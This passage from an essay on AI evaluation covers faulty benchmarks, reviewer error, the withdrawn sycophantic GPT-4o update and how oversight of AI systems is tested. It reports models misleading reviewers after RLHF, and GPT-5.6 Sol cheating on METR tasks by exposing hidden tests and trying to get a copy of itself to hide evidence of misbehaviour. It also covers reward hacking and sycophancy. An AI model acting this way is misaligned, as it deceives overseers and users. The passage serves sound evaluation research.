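The two findings are compatible, mainly because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain a higher share of them than the full benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, so if none of the 362 problems OpenAI left out had a fault, the rate across the full benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%.

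METR's sample of 27 problems was also very small. Even if it had been random, which it was not, one fault in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. And METR counted only problems where the tests had rejected a correct solution, while OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject one. A model may well write a bad solution to a problem that has an unfair test, and METR's count would then leave that problem out.

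Unfair tests matter more as models improve. OpenAI reports that the best score had risen to 80.9%, which leaves about 96 problems unsolved, and at least 82 problems had serious faults. The two groups do not overlap completely, because models sometimes pass unfair tests. Still, a developer studying the remaining failures would learn a lot about the benchmark's mistakes and perhaps little about the model's.

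### The successor benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in more depth, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 (27.4% of the 731) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the problems were broken.

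The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests inflate a model's score, so a developer who relied on the agents alone would have missed some of the inflation in its own scores. Neither group could find faults in the 445 problems that the first filter had passed.

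In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a more recent audit by the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) went through all 731 problems, repairing 391 and discarding 89, or 480 in total (66%). In 223 cases, the only change specific to the problem was to the files that run the grading, for example to stop them running thousands of irrelevant tests, so the 66% is not the share of problems that had been failing good work. The other repairs and removals included 141 problems whose tests required something the instructions did not state, 34 whose tests were inadequate, and 22 whose instructions gave away part of the answer.

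The auditors were sometimes wrong as well. In the last round of checks, AI agents and a human auditor flagged 200 problems, and software engineers examined every flag. The engineers left 45 problems unchanged at that stage because they found no real fault. For 26 of those, the complaint was that the instructions leaked the solution. Objections to a metric therefore need checking, just as objections to an AI's output do.

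Dan and colleagues checked their corrections by giving the revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original problem nor its solution. They kept a revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar rule to faults, calling a test unfair only after an AI agent has written a solution that follows the instructions but fails the test. The auditors must still judge whether that solution is reasonable, but they can base their judgement on working code.

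SWE-bench Pro also passed work that should have failed. One leading model had copied solutions word for word from the internet on 351 of the problems it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked the source, the model passed only 237 of these. In a separate demonstration, a program that changed none of the project's code got full marks by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED".

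### Wrong answer keys

Faults are just as common in benchmarks where each question has a single correct answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the figure at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

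An error in a single problem can change the scores of several models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a bug in the grading software for one of the hardest problems denied credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Another problem was worded incorrectly, so regrading old answers could not fix it. Epoch corrected the wording and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it.

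*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in six physics benchmarks. Specialists examined answers by GPT-5.6 Sol and sorted the apparent errors by cause. They attributed only 19 of the 308 to the model, 194 to faulty questions or wrong reference answers, and 95 to the grader. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

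These numbers do not mean that the model is right 94% of the time when a benchmark marks it wrong. When the specialists found a faulty question, they recorded the fault without judging the model's answer, and some of those answers may have been poor. In four of the six benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked as a failure, so they could not find questions where a wrong answer key had given the model credit for a wrong answer. Auditing only failures will usually raise scores, whatever the balance of errors in the whole benchmark.

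Wrong answer keys can be obvious once someone looks. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. The question asks which biotic factor (one involving living things) could affect a population's growth. The keyed answer is "destruction of the ozone layer", although another option is a sudden fall in the supply of animal food. Other benchmarks can inherit such errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced one to JudgeBench, which tests whether AI judges can pick the better of two answers. The correct answer was 209.1 metres, but the two choices were 198.7 and 202.7.

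One easy way to find wrong answer keys is to look for questions on which many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested this idea by giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve.

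But the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong answer keys that earlier experts had found among these questions. This signal alone would have missed the other 51, just as a flawed metric can go unnoticed when overseers raise no objection.

An audit can guard against this by including items that nobody has complained about. *From Small to Large* (2026) checked the keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed on or all missed, but 60 were chosen at random from those that all 12 models had answered correctly. The auditor, itself an AI model, could not see which group a question belonged to or what the other models had answered. It objected to 136 keys, and 125 of those objections survived after a second reviewer was required to argue for the published key. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points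 and barely changed the models' ranking. Wrong keys may therefore matter a good deal when measuring a model's accuracy but very little when choosing between two models.

A random sample can also put an upper limit on how many errors remain. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, checked 100 randomly chosen items from a security benchmark and found no wrong labels, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). The error rate could still be as high as about 3%, assuming the reviewers could recognise a wrong label.

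### When the output misleads the reviewer

Reviewers cannot always recognise bad work, and some AI outputs make it harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The training made the model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. It raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

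In the noise formula, this is a rise in f, and it can look like progress. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good both before and after training, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones. If training raises the share of bad outputs they accept from 10% to 30%, the overall acceptance rate rises from 39% to 49%. Dividing by 68%, as METR did, would make the share of good outputs appear to rise from 57% to 72%.

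METR's maintainers were probably harder to fool than the people in the 2024 experiment, because they were experts reviewing code from their own projects and METR offered them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. But real projects do accept AI-written code with visible warning signs. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-written proposals to reorganise code that it studied. Many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from a program that checks code for likely mistakes. Some triggered security warnings, and the maintainers merged them with no visible discussion of security.

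This is only weak evidence that f is above zero. An automatic warning is often harmless, many of the same changes also removed old warnings, and the maintainers may have considered the risks without writing anything down. To measure f, researchers would have to know that the accepted changes were bad.

Reviewers can also reject good work because it looks bad. The AWS benchmark contains code that looks dangerous but is safe because of some other protection, and Help Net Security reports that AI models struggled with false alarms on it. A reviewer who makes the same mistake accepts good code less often when it looks risky, so s is lower for that code than for ordinary code. If the reference items are all ordinary, the estimate of s will be too high for risky-looking code, and the reviewer's rejections will seem to count against the metric.

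Reference items therefore have to resemble the outputs under review. Researchers can use old human-written changes to estimate how often maintainers reject good code of that sort, but not how often they accept a plausible mistake by an AI. Planting crude errors would make f seem too low, because reviewers would catch too many of them. AI-written changes that passed the original SWE-bench tests but failed the stronger ones would work better. Researchers could confirm by hand that a sample of these are faulty, remove any sign of who wrote them, and mix them into the next review.

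## Turning a repeated objection into part of the metric

An organisation may rule out reviewer noise and wrong answer keys and still face a recurring objection that none of its scores reflect. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, shortly before it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but its scores were good. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days.

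### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked its models at the time. Offline evaluations tested each new version on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

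The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not name it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company relied on the encouraging test results over the testers' vague complaint.

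After the release on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to training, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had therefore widened its training metric and made the model worse, while its launch-approval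 tests still had a gap.

Afterwards, it began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would give interactive testing more weight.

Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The episode is weaker evidence for trusting testers than it first appears, because OpenAI describes one vague warning that proved right and doesn't say how many similar warnings proved wrong. A feeling that something is off can justify delaying a launch while people look for the cause, but it can become part of a metric only after somebody works out what the feeling is about.

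### When an objection belongs in the metric

The research on judges, doctors and programmers suggests four conditions for widening a metric, although none of the studies sets them out together:

- Several reviewers raise the objection independently and blind.
- They still hold it after getting feedback and better information.
- It names something that matters whether or not a reviewer approves.
- The organisation can measure it on cases that nobody overrode.

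Independence matters because a reviewer who hears a colleague complain may start looking for the same fault. Suppose each reviewer makes a particular complaint about one in ten good outputs. Three reviewers working separately would all make it about the same good output only one time in a thousand. If two of them follow the first, that rises to one time in ten. Reviewers should also not know how the metric scored an output or whether an AI produced it, since some programmers hold AI-written code to a stricter standard. Reviewers may word the same objection differently. "Too eager", "odd tone" and "never disagrees with me" might all describe sycophancy, and someone has to read the comments to decide. The objection doesn't need majority support, because a specialist may notice a problem that most reviewers miss.

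Independent reviewers can still share a mistake, so they should see how similar cases turned out before anyone acts on their complaint. If a doctor stops admitting patients with a harmless symptom once she sees how well they do at home, the metric doesn't need to change. If she accepts the figures but still objects to discharging a patient to the street, the metric probably leaves out something that matters.

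The feedback should consist of outcomes and checked facts. An AI system's account of its own work is a poor substitute, because it can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display for checking the work of a web-browsing AI agent. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reviewer who drops an objection after reading an AI system's account of its work may therefore have been right to object.

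"Reviewers dislike it" cannot be a criterion, because it would make the reviewers right by definition. A useful check is to ask whether the problem would matter if no reviewer ever noticed it. A patient discharged to the street is worse off whether or not the doctor knows. Wordy code takes longer to edit, which researchers could confirm by timing people. A reviewer's taste in variable names may have no such consequence, unless the project needs a shared convention. Sycophancy easily passes the check, because a model that urges someone to act rashly can harm a person who enjoys the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, whereas users' thumbs-up ratings record little besides approval. The concern must also be legitimate, which rules out biases such as some judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants.

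If an organisation measures a new criterion only on overridden cases, the score will depend on how often people step in. Suppose an algorithm recommends sending 2,000 patients home. Doctors override 200 recommendations, ask those patients about housing, and learn that 40 have nowhere safe to go. If 5% of the other 1,800 are in the same position, the hospital has missed 90 more, over two-thirds of the total. If the doctors then became less careful and overrode half as often, the hospital might record 20 unsafe recommendations instead of 40, and the algorithm would seem to have improved. The hospital can avoid this by asking every patient, or a random sample, about housing.

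Before the GPT-4o launch, nobody had named the fault that made the testers uneasy or had a test for it. Their complaint was a good reason to investigate, but it was not ready to be added to a metric.

### Revising the metric

When a reviewer overrides an output, they should write down what is wrong with it and what would have been better, before reading anyone else's comments. Reasons picked from a fixed menu are easier to count, but the menu leaves out any its designer did not foresee. It also helps to record the prediction separately from the decision, as the Seattle doctors did when they rated medical need.

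The next task is to turn the objection into a rule that a stranger could apply. "The model is sycophantic" is too vague, but two people could check the same conversation against the rule "The model withdraws a correct statement when the user objects without offering new evidence." This narrower rule doesn't cover flattery or encouragement of rash decisions, so a single objection may need several criteria.

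Someone then has to choose a way of measuring each criterion. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help with this. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each one. Some checks are short programs, and others are instructions to a second language model that acts as a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. It uses two measures:

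coverage = bad outputs that the check fails / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that the check fails / all good outputs

Suppose people have reviewed 100 answers and marked 20 as sycophantic. One check looks for words of praise. It fails 12 of the 20 sycophantic answers and 24 of the other 80, for a coverage of 60% and a false failure rate of 30%. Another check asks a second model whether the answer abandoned a correct claim under pressure. It fails 16 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, for a coverage of 80% and a false failure rate of 5%. The second check is clearly better, but it may be less accurate than these figures suggest. If the organisation tried 50 checks on the same 100 answers and kept the best, that check's results were probably due partly to luck, so the organisation should measure both rates again on answers it didn't use to choose the check.

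Fresh cases also show what happens when the fault is rare. If 20 answers in 1,000 are sycophantic, a check with the same two rates will flag 16 of them, along with 49 of the other 980. Only about a quarter of the 65 flags are correct, and the raw score of 6.5% is more than three times the true rate of 2%. The formula that corrects for reviewer noise works here too, with flags in place of acceptances:

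true share of bad outputs = (share flagged − false failure rate) / (coverage − false failure rate)

which gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. The check can therefore give a fair estimate of how sycophantic a model is overall, even though most of its individual flags are wrong. It would be a poor reason to reject any particular answer.

The last step is to apply the new rule to old results. Otherwise a model that OpenAI tested last year under the old rule could seem better than this year's model only because nobody had checked it for sycophancy. Publishing the scores under both rules shows readers how much of a change in score comes from the rule. Re-scoring also tests the measure. If a sycophancy check gave the withdrawn GPT-4o update the same score as the version before it, the check would have missed the change that users noticed. Telling the two versions apart is only a minimum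 requirement, though, because the designers already know which one should do worse.

### Adding an outcome or replacing one

Sometimes the objection is that the metric leaves something out. At other times it is that the outcome already in the metric is a bad substitute for the target. The framework that Guerdan and colleagues developed helps to distinguish these. They write Y* for the target, which nobody observes, and Y for the recorded outcome. Every metric depends on some rule, F, for estimating the target from the records. In simplified form, with X for the recorded facts and D for past decisions:

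estimate of Y* = F(X, D, Y)

Most developers use the simplest rule, which is to assume that Y* and Y are the same.

Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of error. Outcome measurement error means that Y differs systematically from the target, and it is a reason to look for a better outcome. The other four arise when decisions affect outcomes:

- **Intervention effects:** the decision itself changes what happens, as when a hospital stay prevents a crisis.
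- **Selective labels:** outcomes exist only after one decision, such as release on bail.
- **Selection bias:** the facts of a case influenced who received that decision, so some groups are over-represented in the records.
- **Confounding:** something that nobody recorded influenced both the decision and the outcome.

These four problems can distort the evidence about a sensible outcome. Better data or statistical methods may correct them without changing what the metric counts. But if the metric omits a payoff, the natural remedy is to add it.

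One way to decide whether to add a new outcome to the metric or replace the old one with it is to hold the new outcome fixed and ask whether the old one still matters. If two bleeding patients both have a safe place to sleep, a hospital would still care whether one of them died within 30 days, so housing should be added to the three recorded events. The answer is different for health cost in the study that gave Guerdan and colleagues one of their main examples.

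*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and treated high costs as a sign of high need. Such algorithms were also usually judged by how well they predicted cost, as in the Society of Actuaries' comparison of the ten most widely used.

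By that standard, the algorithm treated Black and white patients alike. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons Black patients received less care, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, are barriers such as transport and work, and their relationships with doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' need.

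The researchers then trained new algorithms on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm that predicted total cost.

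If two patients are equally ill but one spent less on care last year, nobody choosing patients by need would want to rank that patient lower. The programme should therefore replace cost as its measure of need. Adding illness to the metric and weighting the two equally would only halve the penalty for having spent less. If the health system also wants to save money, which was part of the programme's purpose, it can measure savings as a separate aim.

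Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, in which an algorithm is trained on one outcome and tested against others that experts consider reasonable. In the health-cost case, cost might have passed a test on all patients together, because each of the new algorithms predicted the outcomes it was not trained on reasonably well. The problem became obvious only when the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and argues that the algorithm would have passed conventional tests of validity, since cost is reliable and well measured. Organisations should therefore compare outcomes within groups that may have had unequal access to whatever produces the record. They may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that one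 method could pick the least biased of three health outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients.

Doctors' decisions would have given little warning. The algorithm referred patients with fairly high scores to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors may have noticed more than these percentages reflect. Still, a hospital that waited for repeated overrides might never have replaced cost as the metric.

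An organisation could also use the experts' decisions as the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues describe a method by De-Arteaga and co-authors that does this where experts consistently make the same decision, and uses the recorded outcome everywhere else. The method is a quick way to include aims that nobody has defined, but it assumes that experts are right when they agree. If they share a systematic mistake, the algorithm will learn to repeat it and will score well for doing so.

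There is little experimental evidence to guide these choices. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people working with predictive algorithms and found that 66 treated the recorded outcome as the target and gave people no information that the algorithm lacked. They knew of no experiment that separated justified distrust of a model that predicts the wrong outcome from a general dislike of algorithms. Their framework also leaves out systems that generate text or images, so it applies to ChatGPT only by analogy.

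### Four ways to count a new criterion

An organisation that adds a criterion must also decide how that criterion affects the score. It can give the criterion a weight, make it a hard constraint that every output has to meet, exclude the cases that fail it, or report it as a separate score. This choice can matter more than which criterion is added. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got three very different results from the same data by changing how it counted cheating.

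METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

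An invented example shows why the counting rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves one honestly, fails one honestly, and gets the correct answer on the other eight by cheating.

| How the metric treats cheating | Score on the ten invented tasks | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint: cheating counts as failure | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
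| Exclusion: discard the attempts | 1 of 2 (50%) | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| No criterion: cheating counts as success | 9 of 10 (90%) | over 270 hours |
| Weight: cheating earns half a success | 5 of 10 (50%) | none |
| Separate score | 10% solved honestly, 80% cheated | none |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for anyone deciding whether to give the model real work, because a programmer who asks for working code has no use for a program that only fools the tests. But it can understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been harder. Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because it credits the model with skills it never showed.

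Discarding the attempts is a fair compromise only if the discarded cases resemble the rest. METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Exclusion is easier to defend when the case itself is faulty, as with a benchmark question that has no correct answer, because the decision to drop it does not depend on what the model did.

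METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer notes that the lowest one puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best available. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not affect its conclusions. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks where the model cheated to learn how it would have done honestly, because no counting rule could show that.

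A weight suits criteria that people really do trade against each other, such as the length of an explanation and how much it covers. The danger is that a high score on one criterion can pay for a serious failure on another. Suppose a model's training reward combines quality, P, with user approval, U:

reward = (1 − w) × P + w × U

In this example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When the weight on approval, w, is 0.2, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. When w is 0.4, the flattering answer earns more, 0.72 to 0.68. The rewards are equal when w is one-third. Adding the approval term reduced the influence of quality even though nobody lowered the quality standard, which is close to what OpenAI thinks happened to GPT-4o.

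A hard constraint prevents this kind of trade. It suits failures that no other strength should excuse, such as a discharge rule missing more than 1% of dangerous bleeds. But it also rejects good work whenever a check wrongly fails it, and these errors add up across checks. If a coding benchmark has ten independent checks and each wrongly fails 5% of good changes, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good changes will pass them all. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour avoids part of this problem because the constraint applies to a whole model, and a measure too unreliable to judge a single answer can still give a good estimate over thousands.

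A separate score is usually the safest way to start. It keeps the old results comparable and does not require everyone to agree on a weight. For example, after METR's study of code maintainers, a benchmark could have reported code quality beside the share of tests passed. A separate score also gives an organisation time to find out how often the new check is wrong. But people may ignore it. Before GPT-4o's release, the testers' impressions were in effect a separate result, and OpenAI gave the numbers more weight. An organisation that reports a criterion separately should decide beforehand how bad the result must be to stop a launch.

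### How a wider metric can go wrong

Reviewers' standards can change while they review. Shankar and colleagues observed this when they asked nine people who used language models at work to try EvalGen. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide on their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterward, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before seeing a model's outputs.

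Later research found the same pattern, although the studies were also small or exploratory. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had already written criteria added more about formatting and readability once they saw the outputs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent, and several changed their goals partway through. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Before seeing the prices, they had no reason to think the question needed a rule for which price to use.

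Some of this drift is learning. A reviewer who discovers that prices vary understands the task better. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the possibility that reviewers are fitting their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. If one model writes long bulleted lists, "avoids bulleted lists" may start to seem important. To check, an organisation can settle the wording of a criterion on one batch of outputs, then give a batch from other models to reviewers who have not seen the criterion. If they raise the same concern unprompted, it probably reflects more than the first model's habits.

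Drift can also distort comparisons. If a reviewer grades one model's outputs and then tightens her standards before grading another's, the second model will seem worse even if the two are equally good. Mixing the outputs in random order spreads the change across both models. Once the criterion is settled, she should regrade the outputs she graded earlier.

A widened metric can turn its writer's taste into a standard of quality. This is particularly risky with formatting and tone, where reviewers may agree because they have similar backgrounds. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Some may like a warm tone that the company's testers find cloying. OpenAI could let users choose how warm the model is and still test whether it abandons correct statements under pressure, since that misleads people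 whatever tone they prefer.

Any criterion that affects training also gives a model something new to exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model, which is especially hard when the model can write and run code. The problem is now common enough that MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites several benchmarks built to measure it. A model can game a sycophancy test more simply. If the test rewards standing firm whenever a user objects, the model can score well by never admitting a mistake. The test therefore needs some cases where the user is right and others where the user is wrong.

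Even a falling rate of detected cheating can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

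Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some test cases out of training and having people continue to review outputs that pass. Those reviewers should not know which criteria the metric now contains. If they keep making the old complaint about outputs that score well on the new criterion, either the definition was too narrow or the model has learned to satisfy the test without fixing the fault.

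## Why the metric is revised before the oversight arrangement

Widening a metric takes time, and until it happens every justified override can lower the score. An organisation watching that score can protect it more quickly by letting its overseers override the AI less often. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, makes a serious case for limiting human oversight when it does not work.

### A test for human oversight

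Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Mannheim, was writing about the European Union's AI Act when it was still a proposal. The Act relies on people to catch harmful errors by high-risk AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or patients for treatment. Walter objects that people often accept wrong advice or "correct" advice that was right. He cites research on British police who believed a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it did, and on American judges whose overrides harmed defendants.

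Walter proposes that developers test oversight in every high-risk use before anyone relies on it. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with an estimate of the outcomes if nobody had intervened. Where possible, the test should also give overseers feedback on their past decisions. In an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people spot the bias but did not improve their average decisions, while feedback improved both. If oversight still fails to prevent harm, makes it worse or adds a new bias, Walter wants the law to limit or prohibit it.

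Walter rejects abolishing oversight, citing the child-protection workers in Allegheny County who overrode many faulty risk scores. His principle is hard to dispute, since an overseer who makes decisions worse harms people while reassuring everyone that they are safe.

Later work in Europe uses a similar standard. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply any of these standards, someone has to decide which harms to count.

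### How a wider metric can reverse the result

Suppose an AI system recommends admission or discharge for 1,000 patients with bleeding, and the hospital scores each decision as the bleeding study did, by the three recorded events. The system gets 900 right. Doctors then override 90 of its recommendations. Thirty of these overrides correct a recommendation that the metric counts as wrong. In the other 60, the doctors admit a patient the system would have sent home, and the patient has none of the three events.

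Score without oversight = 900

Score with oversight = 900 + 30 − 60 = 870

By Walter's test, the hospital would do better without the doctors' overrides. But suppose that 45 of those 60 patients had nowhere safe to recover, and that discharge would have harmed them in a way the metric leaves out. The hospital widens the metric to count admission as correct for such patients. The system's recommendation for those 45 is now wrong, and the doctors' decision is right:

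Widened score without oversight = 900 − 45 = 855

Widened score with oversight = 870 + 45 = 915

The doctors have not changed a single decision, yet oversight has gone from costing 30 correct decisions to adding 60. The general formula is

benefit of oversight = f − o + h + r

where f is the number of failures that overseers fix and o is the number of passes they overturn. Of those overturned passes, h is the number that the widened metric counts as failures, and r is the number for which it accepts the overseer's replacement. When there are only two options, h and r are equal, because if one option is wrong the other is right. The doctors therefore break even if 15 of the 60 patients, or a quarter, had nowhere safe to go.

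With more than two options, a replacement can fail too. A maintainer might throw out messy code that passes every test and write tidy code that breaks something. If none of the 45 replacements were acceptable, r would be zero, but oversight would still come out ahead:

| Metric | Score without oversight | Score with oversight | Benefit of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 870 | −30 |
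| Widened, and all 45 replacements pass | 855 | 915 | +60 |
| Widened, but none of the 45 replacements passes | 855 | 870 | +15 |

These figures assume, among other things, that the new criterion affects the cases nobody overrode in the same way with or without oversight. If the doctors also let the system discharge 84 other patients to unsafe places, both widened scores fall by 84, to 771 and 831, and the benefit is still 60. But the doctors have protected only 45 of 129 such patients, so oversight can be better than none and still be poor.

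The example also assumes that the 30 corrections stay correct. If ten of them sent home people with nowhere safe to go, the benefit would shrink from 60 to 40, because each of those ten would count as a mistake by the system instead of by the doctors. The example also treats every mistake as equally bad, although a night on the street may do far more harm than an unnecessary night in hospital. And it leaves out the selective labels problem, since the hospital cannot observe whether someone it admitted would have come back within the month.

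A wider metric can also make overseers look worse. Walter wants tests to look for new biases that people introduce, and a metric without a measure of fairness would miss them. A wider metric could instead favour the judges in Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing. Walter cites the study as a case of judges wrongly overruling an algorithm, but their leniency towards young defendants may have served an aim that the measured outcomes leave out.

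Walter could accept all of this, since he writes about preventing harm and does not tie his test to any one score. But if the hospital runs his test before looking into the doctors' objection, it will limit their power because of a score that leaves out their reason for using that power.

Feedback has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital tells its doctors that 60 of their 90 overrides were mistakes, and they stop making that kind of override but keep making the other 30. The original score rises from 870 to 930, which looks like successful training, but the widened score falls from 915 to 885.

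### When a robot should obey

There is formal support for settling the metric first in Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The two share the same goals, but only the person knows what those goals are, and the person sometimes gives a bad order. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much weight the person puts on each feature. Milli and colleagues measure what the robot gains by acting on its own estimate:

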